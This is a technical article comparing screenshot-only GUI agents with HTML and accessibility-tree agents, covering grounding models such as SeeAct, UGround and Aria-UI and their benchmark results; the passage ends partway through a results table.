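# Screenshot-Only GUI Agents Compared with HTML and Accessibility-Tree Agents

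## What a GUI agent sees and how it acts

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a graphical user interface, meaning the windows, pages, buttons and menus people use to operate a computer or phone. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "file this expense claim", and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it judges the task finished. Nearly all current agents run on a large language model, usually one that also accepts images.

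GUI agents differ in what their model receives. A screenshot-only agent (some papers write "pure-vision agent") receives only an image of the screen. A structure-based agent reads text that describes the interface, with or without a screenshot. The text is either HTML, the source of a web page, or an accessibility tree, a compact list of interface elements made for tools such as the screen readers that blind people use. Developers like screenshots partly because every graphical program draws a screen, while many programs provide poor text descriptions of their interfaces or none. Both kinds of agent still often fail on long tasks, and it is hard to tell which failures come from relying on screenshots and which would affect any agent.

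### The loop

An agent works in steps. At each one it takes in the current screen or its text description, picks an action, carries it out and looks again. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write one step as

*aₜ* ~ π(*g*, *oₜ*, *mₜ*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *oₜ* is the observation at step *t*, *mₜ* is what the agent has kept from earlier steps, and *aₜ* is the next action. π is the policy, in practice a model, that uses *g*, *oₜ* and *mₜ* to choose *aₜ*. The ~ sign means the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same screen can lead to different actions on different runs.

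The formula has no term for the computer's state because the agent never receives it. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that state as including application memory, files, databases, the network and hidden parts of the page. An observation is only a partial view of this state, so the literature models the task as a "partially observable Markov decision process". Suppose an agent presses a button to send a form and the screen does not change. The server may have accepted the form without the page updating, or the form may never have arrived. Neither the next screenshot nor the page's HTML shows which happened.

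So the agent has to carry information forward. A common approach is to keep a window of the last *k* steps, each with its screenshot, the model's written reasoning and the action. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) does this for a screenshot-only agent. The agent loses information from earlier steps unless it repeated that information in its later reasoning or can find it on the screen again.

The model requests an action, such as a mouse click, and ordinary software executes it and sends back the result. The AI company Anthropic calls this exchange the "agent loop" on its *Computer use tool* page. In the *OSWorld* test environment (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps. The agent can also output WAIT, which is useful because pages take time to load.

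### One button, three views

Suppose a browser window 1280 pixels wide and 720 high shows a web form on a page too short to scroll. The form ends in a blue "Submit" button that spans 560 to 720 pixels from the window's left edge and 570 to 640 pixels from its top. A cookie notice fills the bottom 120 pixels of the window and covers the lower 40 pixels of the button, including its center and label. The top 30 pixels of the button are still visible, and a person could click there.

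In HTML, much shortened, the page looks like this:

```html
<form action="/claims">
  <label for="email">Email</label>
  <input id="email" type="email">
  <button id="send" type="submit">Submit</button>
</form>
<div id="cookies" style="position:fixed; bottom:0;
     width:100%; height:120px; z-index:1000">
  We use cookies. <button id="ok">Accept</button>
</div>
```

An agent can learn from this text that the button exists, what its label is and which form it sends. It can't read where the button appears on the screen, because the browser works that out from the whole page, its style rules and the size of the window. The text does show that the notice is fixed at the bottom of the window and has a high `z-index`, the number that sets which element lies on top. A capable model might infer from this that the notice covers something near the bottom of the window, but not that it covers the Submit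 button. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave their agents HTML with this kind of style information in *Read More, Think More*. Many agents get a version without it, because the HTML of a real page can be very long.

The accessibility tree for the same page is shorter:

```
[11] textbox "Email"
[12] button "Submit"
[20] text "We use cookies."
[21] button "Accept"
```

The agent's software adds the numbers so that the model can refer to an element. Each entry gives a role, a name and, where it applies, a state such as "disabled". The entries don't show that the cookie notice overlaps the Submit button, and the entry for Submit would be the same without the notice. The tree can differ from what a person sees in other ways too. W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* shows a heading that stays in the tree although it is placed far off the screen, and another that is left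 out because its author marked it `aria-hidden`, which doesn't change how it looks. Desktop trees often hold more. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives its agents a tree that lists each element's status, position and text. An agent could calculate from the positions of the button and the notice that they overlap, but it would still have to guess which is on top.

The screenshot shows a plain blue strip, 160 pixels wide and 30 high, below the email field. Directly under the strip is a grey bar with the words "We use cookies" and an "Accept" button near the right edge. The overlap is obvious in the image, but the strip has no visible name because the bar covers the word "Submit". An agent has to infer from the strip's colour and its place at the end of the form that it is the submit button. The image also doesn't show what the strip is connected to, or whether it is a working button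 or only a picture of one.

### Naming the element or pointing at it

A structure-based agent usually acts by identifier. It writes something like `click('12')`, and a browser-automation program such as Playwright finds element 12 and clicks it. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the checks the program makes before a click. The reference must match exactly one element, and that element must be visible, enabled and no longer moving, which by Playwright's definition means it has the same position in two consecutive animation frames. No other element may cover the click point.

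The Submit button passes every check but the last. It counts as "visible" because Playwright requires only a box of non-zero size and no style that hides it. But automated clicks normally go to the middle of the element, according to *Clicking issues*, a help page for ChromeDriver, a similar program for Chrome. The middle of this button is at (640, 605), five pixels inside the area the notice covers, so the click fails even though 30 pixels of the button remain visible and clickable. Playwright waits for the obstruction to go away and then gives up with a timeout error, while ChromeDriver returns "Element is not clickable". The web standard for such programs now has its own error for this case, "element click intercepted", according to Mozilla's bug tracker.

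This failure at least produces an error message. If the software passes the message to the agent, the agent can look for an obstacle, find the notice in its list and click element 21, "Accept", before it tries again. Developers can also tell Playwright to force the click, which turns off the check for covering elements. The notice still receives the click because it is on top, but Playwright no longer reports an error. Another option is to send a click event to the button in code, without moving the mouse. This works, although a person clicking at that point would have hit the notice.

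A model may give a numeric identifier that is not on the page, or choose an element that doesn't support the action, such as a button when the action is typing. Enomoto and colleagues count both mistakes, along with intercepted clicks, in their error analysis.

A screenshot-only agent acts by giving screen coordinates. In this example, `click(640, 590)` submits the form, where the click by identifier had failed. But `click(640, 605)`, fifteen pixels lower, lands on the cookie notice and does nothing. The agent gets no error, because the software executed the click as instructed. It has to notice that the next screenshot matches the last one, and it can easily mistake the failed click for a slow server response.

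Models accept images only up to a certain size, so software shrinks large screenshots first. In Anthropic's example, a laptop screen of 3456 by 2234 pixels shrinks to roughly 1372 by 887, a factor of about 2.5, so a strip 30 pixels high would reach the model 12 pixels high. The model answers with a position in the smaller image, which software then has to scale back up. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats this scaling as the most useful thing for a developer to get right, since a missed click spoils every step after it. If the notice slides into view after the agent takes its screenshot, coordinates that were correct in the screenshot point at the wrong thing, and a bare coordinate click comes with none of Playwright's checks.

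### Who decides and who finds the spot

The planner is the model that decides the next action and describes its target in words, for instance "click the blue button below the email field". Grounding is the step from that description to a specific element or screen position. A structure-based planner can do its own grounding by choosing from the list of elements. A screenshot-only agent can use a separate grounding model, which takes a screenshot and a description and returns coordinates. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an agent this way in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*. They call a mistake a planning error if the planner describes the wrong element, and a grounding error if the description is right but the coordinates are wrong.

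Set-of-Mark prompting helps models that can recognize what is in an image but are poor at giving coordinates. Software draws numbered labels on the picture, and the model answers with a number. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents the method for images in general and uses segmentation models, which divide a picture into regions, to place the labels. GUI researchers often place them using positions from the accessibility tree instead, as Cao and colleagues do. An agent that relies on these labels looks at a screenshot but depends on the tree, so it does not count as screenshot-only. The labels can also mislead it, because the tree may not show that one element covers another. Unless the software filters out covered elements, it draws the box for Submit across the edge of the cookie notice, as if the whole button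 were clickable.

A native computer-use model handles perception, reasoning and action itself. In *UI-TARS*, Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes in screenshots, writes a short thought and then outputs the click or keystroke. They contrast it with agents assembled from a general model, hand-written prompts and add-on modules. In an assembled agent, a developer can replace the planner and keep the grounding model. A native model avoids the hand-offs between parts, but it needs training data that shows perception, reasoning and action together over whole tasks, and Qin and colleagues point out that people have rarely recorded such data. Its errors are also harder to sort, because a wrong click may not come with a separate description of the target to check it against.

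### Seeing is one choice, acting another

How an agent sees the computer does not determine how it acts. An agent that sees only screenshots can still open a terminal window, type a command that edits a file, and read the result in the next screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from the XLANG Lab, all the models observed the computer through screenshots but did much of the work through code, terminal commands and files. To submit the form, an agent might send the data to the server with a command instead of clicking the button. The cookie notice would then be irrelevant, as would any warning that the page shows only to people who press Submit.

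An agent that "acts through code" may still be using the graphical interface. Agents in OSWorld write Python for every action, but the Python mostly moves a mouse and presses keys, so `click(640, 605)` fails in the same way whether or not it is inside a program. A shell command, by contrast, bypasses the interface. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that uses clicks and keystrokes for some steps and direct shell access for others. If the model also receives a command's output as text, the agent is no longer strictly screenshot-only, and a good score on a "screenshot" benchmark is weak evidence of what agents can do with screenshots alone.

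### Offline and online tests

An offline benchmark tests an agent on recorded screens. An annotator carries out each task once, and the benchmark stores each screen with the action the annotator took there. The agent sees one recorded screen at a time and predicts the next action. Step accuracy is the share of steps the agent gets right. In the strict version that Gou and colleagues use for phone tasks, the type of action, the element and any typed text must all match the annotator's. Element accuracy measures only how often the agent chooses the right element.

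Xie and colleagues object to recorded tests because these tests penalise correct alternatives. If the person in the recording clicked "Accept" and then "Submit", an agent that goes straight for the visible strip of the Submit button is marked wrong on the first step, although it would have finished sooner on a real page. Some benchmarks that look interactive have the same limit. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) describes one in which the agent moves to the next stored screen only if its action matches the stored path.

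Recorded tests are also too lenient in one respect. After a mistake, the agent still sees the next screen the human reached, so errors never accumulate. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.99 and any mistake caused the task to fail, an agent would complete a 20-step task about 82 percent of the time and a 300-step task about 5 percent of the time, even though its step accuracy would be 99 percent in both cases. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that an agent with high step accuracy can still be unlikely to complete a long task.

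An online benchmark runs the agent in an environment that responds to its actions, such as a live website, a phone emulator, or a virtual machine with real programs. Scoring usually depends on the outcome. In OSWorld, a script written for each task checks only the final state of the machine, for example whether a file has the right contents. The task success rate, which OSWorld 2.0 calls binary completion, is the share of tasks completed in full.

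An all-or-nothing score discards a lot of information about tasks that take a person an hour or more, so OSWorld 2.0 also reports a partial score. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent earns credit for those that the final state meets, regardless of the order in which it completed them. If the form were an expense claim that saved itself as a draft, it might have four equal checkpoints: the right email address, the right amount, a receipt attached, and the claim submitted. An agent that filled in everything but then kept clicking on the cookie notice instead of submitting would score 0.75, as would one that submitted the claim but forgot the receipt. Both would fail under binary completion, and neither score distinguishes the first agent's trouble with the screen from the second's trouble with its memory.

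## UGround: planning in words and clicking by coordinates

When a GUI agent clicks the wrong thing, either its planner chose the wrong action or the click missed the element the planner meant. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, separated these errors by having a person locate the element the planner meant. Their result led some of them to build UGround, a grounding model that needs only a screenshot and a description of the target.

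### SeeAct and the grounding bottleneck

Zheng and colleagues' web agent, SeeAct, splits each step into two stages. In the planning stage GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, receives the task, the previous actions and a screenshot. It writes the next action in words, for example to click the "Find Your Truck" button. It gets no HTML at this point. The grounding stage turns the sentence into a browser event, which consists of an element, an operation such as clicking or typing, and any value to enter. Simple text processing can extract the operation and the value. Finding the element is harder, and the team tried three methods:

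- **Element attributes:** GPT-4V writes down the target's text and type, and a program searches the HTML for a match. This goes wrong when a button has no text, or when its label belongs to a neighbouring element.
- **Textual choices:** a small ranking model picks the 50 likeliest elements from the HTML. GPT-4V then chooses from multiple-choice lists, which include a "none" option.
- **Image annotation:** software draws boxes and labels on the screenshot for the same candidates, much as in Set-of-Mark, and GPT-4V answers with a label.

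All three methods rely on HTML, so SeeAct is a structure-based agent even though its planner works from a screenshot. For comparison, human annotators read the planner's descriptions and picked the element each one described, which the researchers call "oracle" grounding. They tested all four versions on recorded tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites. They used 30 tasks from each of its three test sets. The table gives the percentage of steps with both the right element and the right operation.

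| Grounding method | New tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Image annotation | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Textual choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Human annotator | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

GPT-4V did the planning in every row, and it scored 20 to 32 points higher with a human annotator than with the best automatic method. The drawn labels did surprisingly badly. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 steps in which the description was right and the label was wrong. In 54 of them, the target had no label and GPT-4V made one up. In the other 46, it found the right box but gave the wrong label.

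On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 37.8 percent with textual choices and 51.1 percent when a human annotator did the grounding. GPT-4 completed 13.3 percent using text alone. Human grounding helped more on longer tasks, which the researchers attributed to early grounding errors disrupting later steps, though only 18 of the tasks needed ten or more actions.

The evidence that grounding is the main bottleneck is strongest on the recorded steps. On the live sites, human grounding turned about 13 in 100 tasks from failures into successes, but 49 in 100 still failed. The results with human grounding may also slightly overstate the planner's ability, because a person can guess what a vague description was meant to say. Still, grounding was a well-defined problem that researchers could work on separately, and better planners would not have fixed it.

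### The case for screenshots

Gou and colleagues proposed to solve it without HTML or accessibility trees. They argued that most people operate a computer with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, so an agent with the equivalents should be able to do the same. They also had practical reasons.

One is the time and money needed to run the agent. Models process text and images in units called tokens, and more tokens take more of both. The truck-rental page in Zheng and colleagues' example takes 186,490 tokens as HTML and 1,445 as a screenshot. Gou and colleagues put the difference at up to ten times, but the averages for the recorded Mind2Web pages give a difference of 21 to 30 times. Few agents send the model a whole page, however. SeeAct's ranking model cuts roughly 500 to 600 elements down to 50, and accessibility trees are shorter than HTML. Producing a tree can also be slow, especially on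 desktops and phones, and the delay recurs at every step of a long task.

Screenshots also work on every platform, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers desktop, phone and web programs, uses only screenshots in its main test.

Where text descriptions do exist, they are often faulty. Gou and colleagues cite a yearly survey by the accessibility organisation WebAIM, which runs an automatic checker on the home pages of a million popular websites. That edition, WebAIM (2024), found accessibility errors on 95.9 percent of the pages, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. The share of pages with errors fell to 94.8 percent in WebAIM (2025) but has since returned to 95.9 percent, according to Ott (2026) in *This, Still Not for Everyone*. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average page now has 56.1 errors, up from 51 the year before.

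The average of 56.8 errors per page in 2024 overstates the problem for agents that read the accessibility tree, because 34.5 of those errors were low-contrast text. Low contrast doesn't affect the tree, and if anything it makes text harder to read in a screenshot. Missing labels matter much more to agents that read the tree. WebAIM found that 35.5 percent of form inputs had no proper label in 2024, and 34.2 percent in 2025.

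Phone apps have similar gaps. Elements that show no text, such as icon buttons, need a written description. In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) checked for these descriptions in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test agents. They found descriptions for 57 percent of such elements in AndroidControl, from 2024, and 18 percent in Rico, from 2017. The two collections cover different apps, so the difference doesn't measure progress over time. Both figures are also somewhat too low, because the count includes some decorative images. Input controls such as text fields and switches had the lowest rate, at 27 percent in AndroidControl.

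Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that, among tappable graphics without text, the ones people tapped while recording AndroidControl's tasks were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than the others on those screens. This bias makes the recordings slightly easier for an agent that reads the accessibility tree than the apps would be in general.

*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of phone agents, points out that accessibility trees include hidden and off-screen elements but omit some visible ones. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes the cookie-notice problem as one that pop-ups cause in general.

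### What a screenshot leaves out

Gou and colleagues overstate the case when they call the rendered screen "information-complete". Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *Tactile*, give the example of a screenshot containing the word "Send". The image usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to a working button, which control will receive the next keystrokes, or what change on the screen would confirm that the message was sent. An accessibility tree often directly lists states such as enabled, focused, selected and expanded. Good visual design shows some of these states too, for example with a greyed-out button or a blinking cursor, but these cues can be tiny and differ between programs.

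A screenshot also doesn't give each element a unique identifier. Suppose a table has ten rows, each with an "Edit" button. A structure-based agent can refer to the button in row seven by its identifying number, and the tree may show which row it sits in. A screenshot-only agent has to describe the button by its surroundings and then click the right one of ten identical buttons. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes the references in a browser's tree as stable enough for short sequences of actions. On a Mac, software can trigger a button's press action through the accessibility system without moving the pointer, so a small shift in the layout doesn't affect it.

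Liu and colleagues tested a tool layer that uses the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the image, and plain visual control last. OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed 50.0 percent of a set of Mac tasks within 100 steps with the tool, compared with 41.1 percent without it. The gain was 10 percentage points on tasks where the programs exposed useful accessibility data and 5.6 points on tasks where they did not. Since success rose even where the tree was poor, some of the benefit probably came from something other than the tree. The test doesn't isolate the tree's value, because the tool also reads text from the image and has the agent check the result of each action.

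Liu and colleagues don't propose giving up screenshots. They acknowledge that real trees are often incomplete, out of date or misleading, and that drawing canvases and remote desktops may expose no useful structure. They object to discarding structure where it is good. Gou and colleagues bet that a model could locate things in an image well enough to make up for the loss.

### One step of SeeAct-V

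Their agent framework, SeeAct-V, keeps SeeAct's two stages and removes HTML from both. A step on a web page goes like this:

1. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the planner, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with the task and a written list of previous actions.
2. The planner explains its reasoning briefly, then writes an action, a description of the target in under 30 words, and any text to enter. Its instructions ask for the location if the screen has several identical elements.
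3. UGround receives the screenshot and the description, but not the task, and returns a pair of coordinates.
4. Software clicks at that point. If the action is typing, it clicks the field first and then enters the text. The next step begins with a new screenshot.

On the form with the cookie notice, the planner might write "blue button below the email field" and UGround might return (640, 585), which is on the visible strip of the Submit button. But the planner's instructions for recorded web tasks tell it to use only fully visible elements and to scroll down if part of one is hidden. That rule makes sense when the edge of the screen cuts off an element on a long page. This page doesn't scroll, so a planner that followed the rule strictly couldn't click Submit until it closed the notice.

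The question to UGround assumes that the target is on the screen, whereas SeeAct's multiple-choice lists had a "none" option. If the planner describes a button that isn't there, UGround will probably return a point anyway, and the software will click on it.

Gou and colleagues argue for separating planning from grounding because no single model, however large, is likely to learn the unusual icons and conventions of every program. Developers can retrain a separate grounding model for a new kind of software without changing the planner. Later teams nevertheless built native computer-use models such as UI-TARS, which *GUICrafter* (Fan et al., 2026) credits with leading performance.

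### Ten million examples from web pages

To learn grounding, a model needs examples that each combine a screenshot, a description of an element, and the coordinates of the element's center. Web pages are an easy source of these examples because a browser can both draw a page and provide the exact box that each HTML element occupies in the picture. Gou and colleagues took about 700,000 addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They opened the pages with Playwright in windows of many sizes, about a third of them shaped like phone screens, and saved 773,000 screenshots.

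The descriptions had to resemble what a planner might write. The team distinguishes visual, positional and functional descriptions. A heart icon on a shopping page, for example, might be described as "hollow heart button", "button below the Pokémon shirt" or "favor the Pokémon shirt". Real descriptions often mix these types.

The software starts with an HTML attribute, such as the element's visible text, an image's alternative text, or the `aria-label` that screen readers speak. Because these are often missing or uninformative, an image-reading model, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, also describes cropped pictures of elements, and a language model shortens the result. Hand-written rules then add positions to some descriptions, such as "at the top of the page" or "between A and B". About 44 percent of the elements have descriptions that use their own text, 11 percent have descriptions from the image model,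 and 23 percent have descriptions that include a position relative to something else.

This process produced 9 million elements. GPT-4o wrote descriptions for another 408,000, and existing web and Android datasets brought the total to 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots. None of the screenshots came from desktop programs.

UGround runs without HTML but learned mostly from it. This is possible because developers can choose which pages to train on and discard bad examples, while a working agent must work on whatever page it is given. The use of HTML still affects the training data. Links make up 69 percent of the elements in the main web dataset, input fields 5 percent and drop-down menus 1 percent. A browser also reports the same box for a button whether or not something covers it. If the form with the cookie notice were in the training data, Submit would be labeled with the point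 (640, 605), which lies under the notice. GPT-4o wrote some of the descriptions and checked that those elements were visible, which removed some covered ones.

### From image slices to coordinates

UGround adapts LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its image encoder takes squares of 224 by 224 pixels, which are far too small to show a legible screen, so UGround cuts a screenshot into as many as 36 squares and encodes each one separately. Six rows of six cover 1344 by 1344 pixels, and nine rows of four cover a tall phone screen of 896 by 2016. A widescreen window needs only four rows of six. A special token at the end of each row helps the language model process the layout.

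Models of this type usually also get a small overview of the whole image. Gou and colleagues left it out because a screen shrunk to 224 pixels shows too little to be useful. When the model was trained only on the main web data, fitting the grid to the shape of the screen raised accuracy on ScreenSpot, the grounding test described below, to 76.9 percent, from 73.2 percent with a fixed square of 1344 pixels.

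Given a description of the target, UGround then generates the matching pixel coordinates as ordinary text, one token at a time, for example "(640, 585)". This needs no special output component, and any planner that can describe a target can use it. *GUI-Actor* (2025), by contrast, does grounding without written coordinates.

### Results on ScreenSpot

ScreenSpot comes from *SeeClick* (2024), which introduced both the test and an earlier grounding model of the same name. It has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and the web. Each instruction has one target, either text or an icon or other widget, and a model succeeds if its point falls inside the target's box. The instructions mostly describe a function, such as "close" for the X that closes a window. Gou and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

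| Target | GPT-4o | SeeClick | UGround | UGround-V1-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone text | 20.2 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 94.1 |
| Phone icons | 24.9 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 83.4 |
| Desktop text | 21.1 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 94.9 |
| Desktop icons | 23.6 | 30.0 | 63.6 | 85.7 |
| Web text | 12.2 | 55.7 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Web icons | 7.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 | 87.9 |
| Average | 18.3 | 53.4 | 73.3 | 89.4 |

GPT-4o's score shows that it could barely locate elements on the screen, even though it was a capable planner, which is why SeeAct-V needed a second model. UGround's largest gains over SeeClick are on icons, and it more than doubled SeeClick's accuracy on desktop icons despite having trained on no desktop screenshots. Many of the remaining grounding errors involved icons whose meaning is specific to one program, such as two cartoon people for the contact list in Microsoft Outlook.

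The V1 versions were trained on the same data mixture but use a newer family of base models, Qwen2-VL. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, scored 77.7 percent, beating the original UGround, which is more than three times its size. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.3 percent. Much of the later progress therefore came from better general-purpose image models.

To find out what the web data contributed, Gou and colleagues trained UGround on parts of the collection. They used a second version of the test, in which GPT-4o looks at the screenshot and rewrites each instruction as a description, as it would in an agent. UGround scored 76.9 percent when trained on the main web dataset alone, 73.4 percent when trained on the other datasets alone, and 81.4 percent when trained on everything. The web data made the biggest difference on desktop icons, with 61.4 percent against 46.4 for the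 other datasets. The team also trained SeeClick's base model on the web data, and it scored 62.4 percent, 10 points above SeeClick, so the data helps even without UGround's architecture.

GPT-4o's descriptions raised the original UGround from 73.3 to 81.4 percent. This is the intended division of labour, in which the planner converts "close" into the X in the corner and the grounding model only has to find an X. The benefit disappears with stronger grounding models. The 72-billion-parameter V1 version scored 89.4 percent on the plain instructions but 84.5 percent on GPT-4o's descriptions. This is probably because GPT-4o sometimes describes the wrong element, and the grounding model never receives the original instruction, which it could have interpreted correctly. The same loss could occur in any agent that passes only a description from one model to the other.

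Even 89.4 percent accuracy would be low for long tasks if it applied to every click, since an agent would land ten clicks in a row only about 33 percent of the time. Accuracy should be higher on everyday tasks, because they mostly involve common elements. ScreenSpot doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from a missed click, since each item is a single click on a fixed image.

### Aria-UI: adding the history of actions

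UGround handles each request without using earlier ones. *Aria-UI* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a grounding model that can also receive the agent's previous actions, either as text alone or as text with earlier screenshots. After an agent has typed into a field, for instance, the next target is likely to be a submit button. On the form with the cookie notice, the previous actions would give such a model further evidence that the unlabelled blue strip is the Submit button.

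Aria-UI scored 82.4 percent on ScreenSpot without any history. Yang and colleagues average over all items rather than over the six categories, which gives UGround a score of 74.1 percent. Aria-UI also benefited from high resolution, and its score fell to 61.1 percent without it. Like UGround, the model runs on images, but its training relied partly on text descriptions of interfaces. To collect desktop examples, the team had an agent explore an Ubuntu computer by choosing elements from the accessibility tree.

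The history helped only slightly on recorded web tasks, where accuracy in choosing the element rose from 57.5 to 58.9 percent. It seemed to help more on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in a running phone emulator, where the success rate with GPT-4o as planner rose from 39.7 to 44.8 percent when Aria-UI received the text history. This is a difference of six tasks, so it is weak evidence for a large effect. Aria-UI's training also doesn't teach it to correct the planner, so if the planner describes the wrong button, a better grounding model is just more likely to click that button.

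## UGround's results on recorded and live tasks

On ScreenSpot, a model only has to find an element that has already been chosen. To test complete agents, Gou and colleagues ran SeeAct-V, with UGround for grounding, on three benchmarks of recorded tasks and two of live tasks. SeeAct-V scored a little higher than agents that read HTML or an accessibility tree on the recorded tasks, and about the same on the live ones. These results date from 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as planners. Newer models have since scored higher.

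### Three tests on recorded screens

The web test, Multimodal-Mind2Web, adds screenshots to the Mind2Web recordings that SeeAct used. It has 1,013 test tasks on more than 100 websites. Gou and colleagues report element accuracy, counting a step as correct if the point the agent selects falls inside the box of the element the annotator used. Some recorded pages are 10,000 pixels high, so software cuts them into blocks 1,000 pixels high and shows the next block when the planner scrolls.

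The phone test, AndroidControl, comes from *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024). Over a year, 20 annotators recorded 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps. Before each action, the annotator typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". In the high-level version of the test, the agent receives only the overall goal, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings. In the low-level version, it also receives the annotator's description of the current step, so it has much less to plan. Gou and colleagues measured step accuracy on 500 random steps.

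The test for desktop programs was *OmniACT* (Kapoor, Butala and colleagues, 2024), a set of 9,802 tasks, about a quarter of which are on websites. The agent writes a complete script of mouse and keyboard commands from one screenshot, without seeing the result of any action. The action score depends first on whether the script has the right types of action in the right order, such as a click and then typing. Clicks outside the target's box, wrong keys and wrong text then lower the score.

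The table gives the scores with GPT-4 as planner. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test and measure | Comparison agent | SeeAct-V with SeeClick | SeeAct-V with UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, element accuracy | 42.3 | 29.6 | 44.8 |
| AndroidControl high-level, step accuracy | 42.1 | 39.4 | 46.2 |
| AndroidControl low-level, step accuracy | 55.0 | 47.2 | 58.0 |
| OmniACT, action score | 17.0 | 28.9 | 31.1 |

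The comparison agent on the web is SeeAct, which chooses among HTML elements. On phones it is M3A, an Android agent from Google DeepMind, in a version that reads only the accessibility tree. On the desktop it is DetACT, which gives GPT-4 the screenshot and a list of the text, icons and colors that other software found in it.

UGround beats SeeClick in every row, so better grounding makes a better agent. Its lead over the two structure-based agents is much smaller and has several possible explanations.

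On the web, UGround's lead comes mostly from unfamiliar sites. The HTML agent was slightly ahead on new tasks on websites that also appear in Mind2Web's training recordings, with 46.4 percent to UGround's 45.1, but UGround led by 44.7 to 38.0 on new websites. This is probably because the HTML agent depends on a small ranking model trained on those recordings, while UGround was trained on a far wider range of sites. The HTML agent also used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, while UGround used one from April 2024, and the newer version could account for an average difference of 2.5 points.

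The phone comparison has flaws that favor each side. UGround's training data included 47,000 elements from AndroidControl's training recordings, whereas M3A had no training on them. But Gou and colleagues followed the standard way of preparing the test, which discards any step where the annotator's tap matches no element in the accessibility tree. Some of those taps land on empty areas, but others land on elements missing from the tree, where a screenshot should help most. The scores for M3A cover only the part of the test that resembles the training recordings. With 500 steps, a lead of 3 or 4 points could be due to chance.

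On this test too, another structure-based agent outscored M3A. Li and colleagues trained a modest language model, PaLM 2S, on their recordings and gave it only text from the accessibility tree. It scored 71.5 percent on high-level steps and 86.6 percent on low-level steps in apps it had seen in training, and 58.5 and 78.5 percent in apps it had not. UGround's result therefore shows an advantage over a structure-based agent without special training, but a developer with recordings from the right apps could have done much better with text. *ScaleTrack* (2025) later reported 77.9 percent on high-level steps and 86.6 percent on low-level steps. It also found that research teams had described the agent's previous actions differently, so scores from different papers are not strictly comparable.

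The gain is largest on OmniACT, but it is weak evidence about how screenshots compare with HTML or accessibility trees, because DetACT also gets its information from the screenshot. SeeAct-V already scored 28.9 with SeeClick, so most of the gain over DetACT came from something other than UGround. Using a trained grounding model, whether SeeClick or UGround, probably helped, and the newer version of GPT-4 may have helped too.

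The scoring may also have contributed. Gou and colleagues corrected wrong file paths and distance calculations in the public scoring program before they scored their own agent, but they took DetACT's score from Kapoor and colleagues. *Ponder & Press* (2024) describes another error in the program, which deducts penalties for scripts with the wrong sequence of actions even though the published formula excludes those scripts from the action score. The effect is visible in GPT-4's published action score of 17.02, which is exactly its sequence score of 38.72 minus its three penalties of 10.53, 7.14 and 4.03. Human volunteers scored 80.14, so every agent was far behind them, whatever the correct scores are.

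### Two tests in running environments

Mind2Web-Live moves tasks from Mind2Web onto the real websites. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) selected 780 tasks and found that 96 no longer worked a year after the recordings were released. They kept 542, of which 104 form the test set. For each task, annotators marked the steps that any successful route must include, called key nodes. For example, an agent looking for top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity, but it can filter and sort in either order. The completion rate is the share of all key nodes that the agent reaches. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches every one of its key nodes.

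AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated phone, and it checks results in the phone's own data. If the task is to send a text message, a program looks for the message in the messaging database. The names, dates and other details in a task change from run to run, so an agent can't just memorize a solution. However, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the test doesn't systematically vary the look of the interface or the data already in the apps.

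The scores below are percentages. The structure-based agent on Mind2Web-Live reads HTML elements as text, and the one on AndroidWorld is the text-only M3A.

| Test and measure | Planner | Structure-based agent | SeeAct-V with UGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web-Live, key nodes reached | GPT-4 | 44.3 | 50.7 |
| Mind2Web-Live, tasks completed | GPT-4 | 21.1 | 23.1 |
| Mind2Web-Live, key nodes reached | GPT-4o | 47.6 | 50.8 |
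| Mind2Web-Live, tasks completed | GPT-4o | 22.1 | 19.2 |
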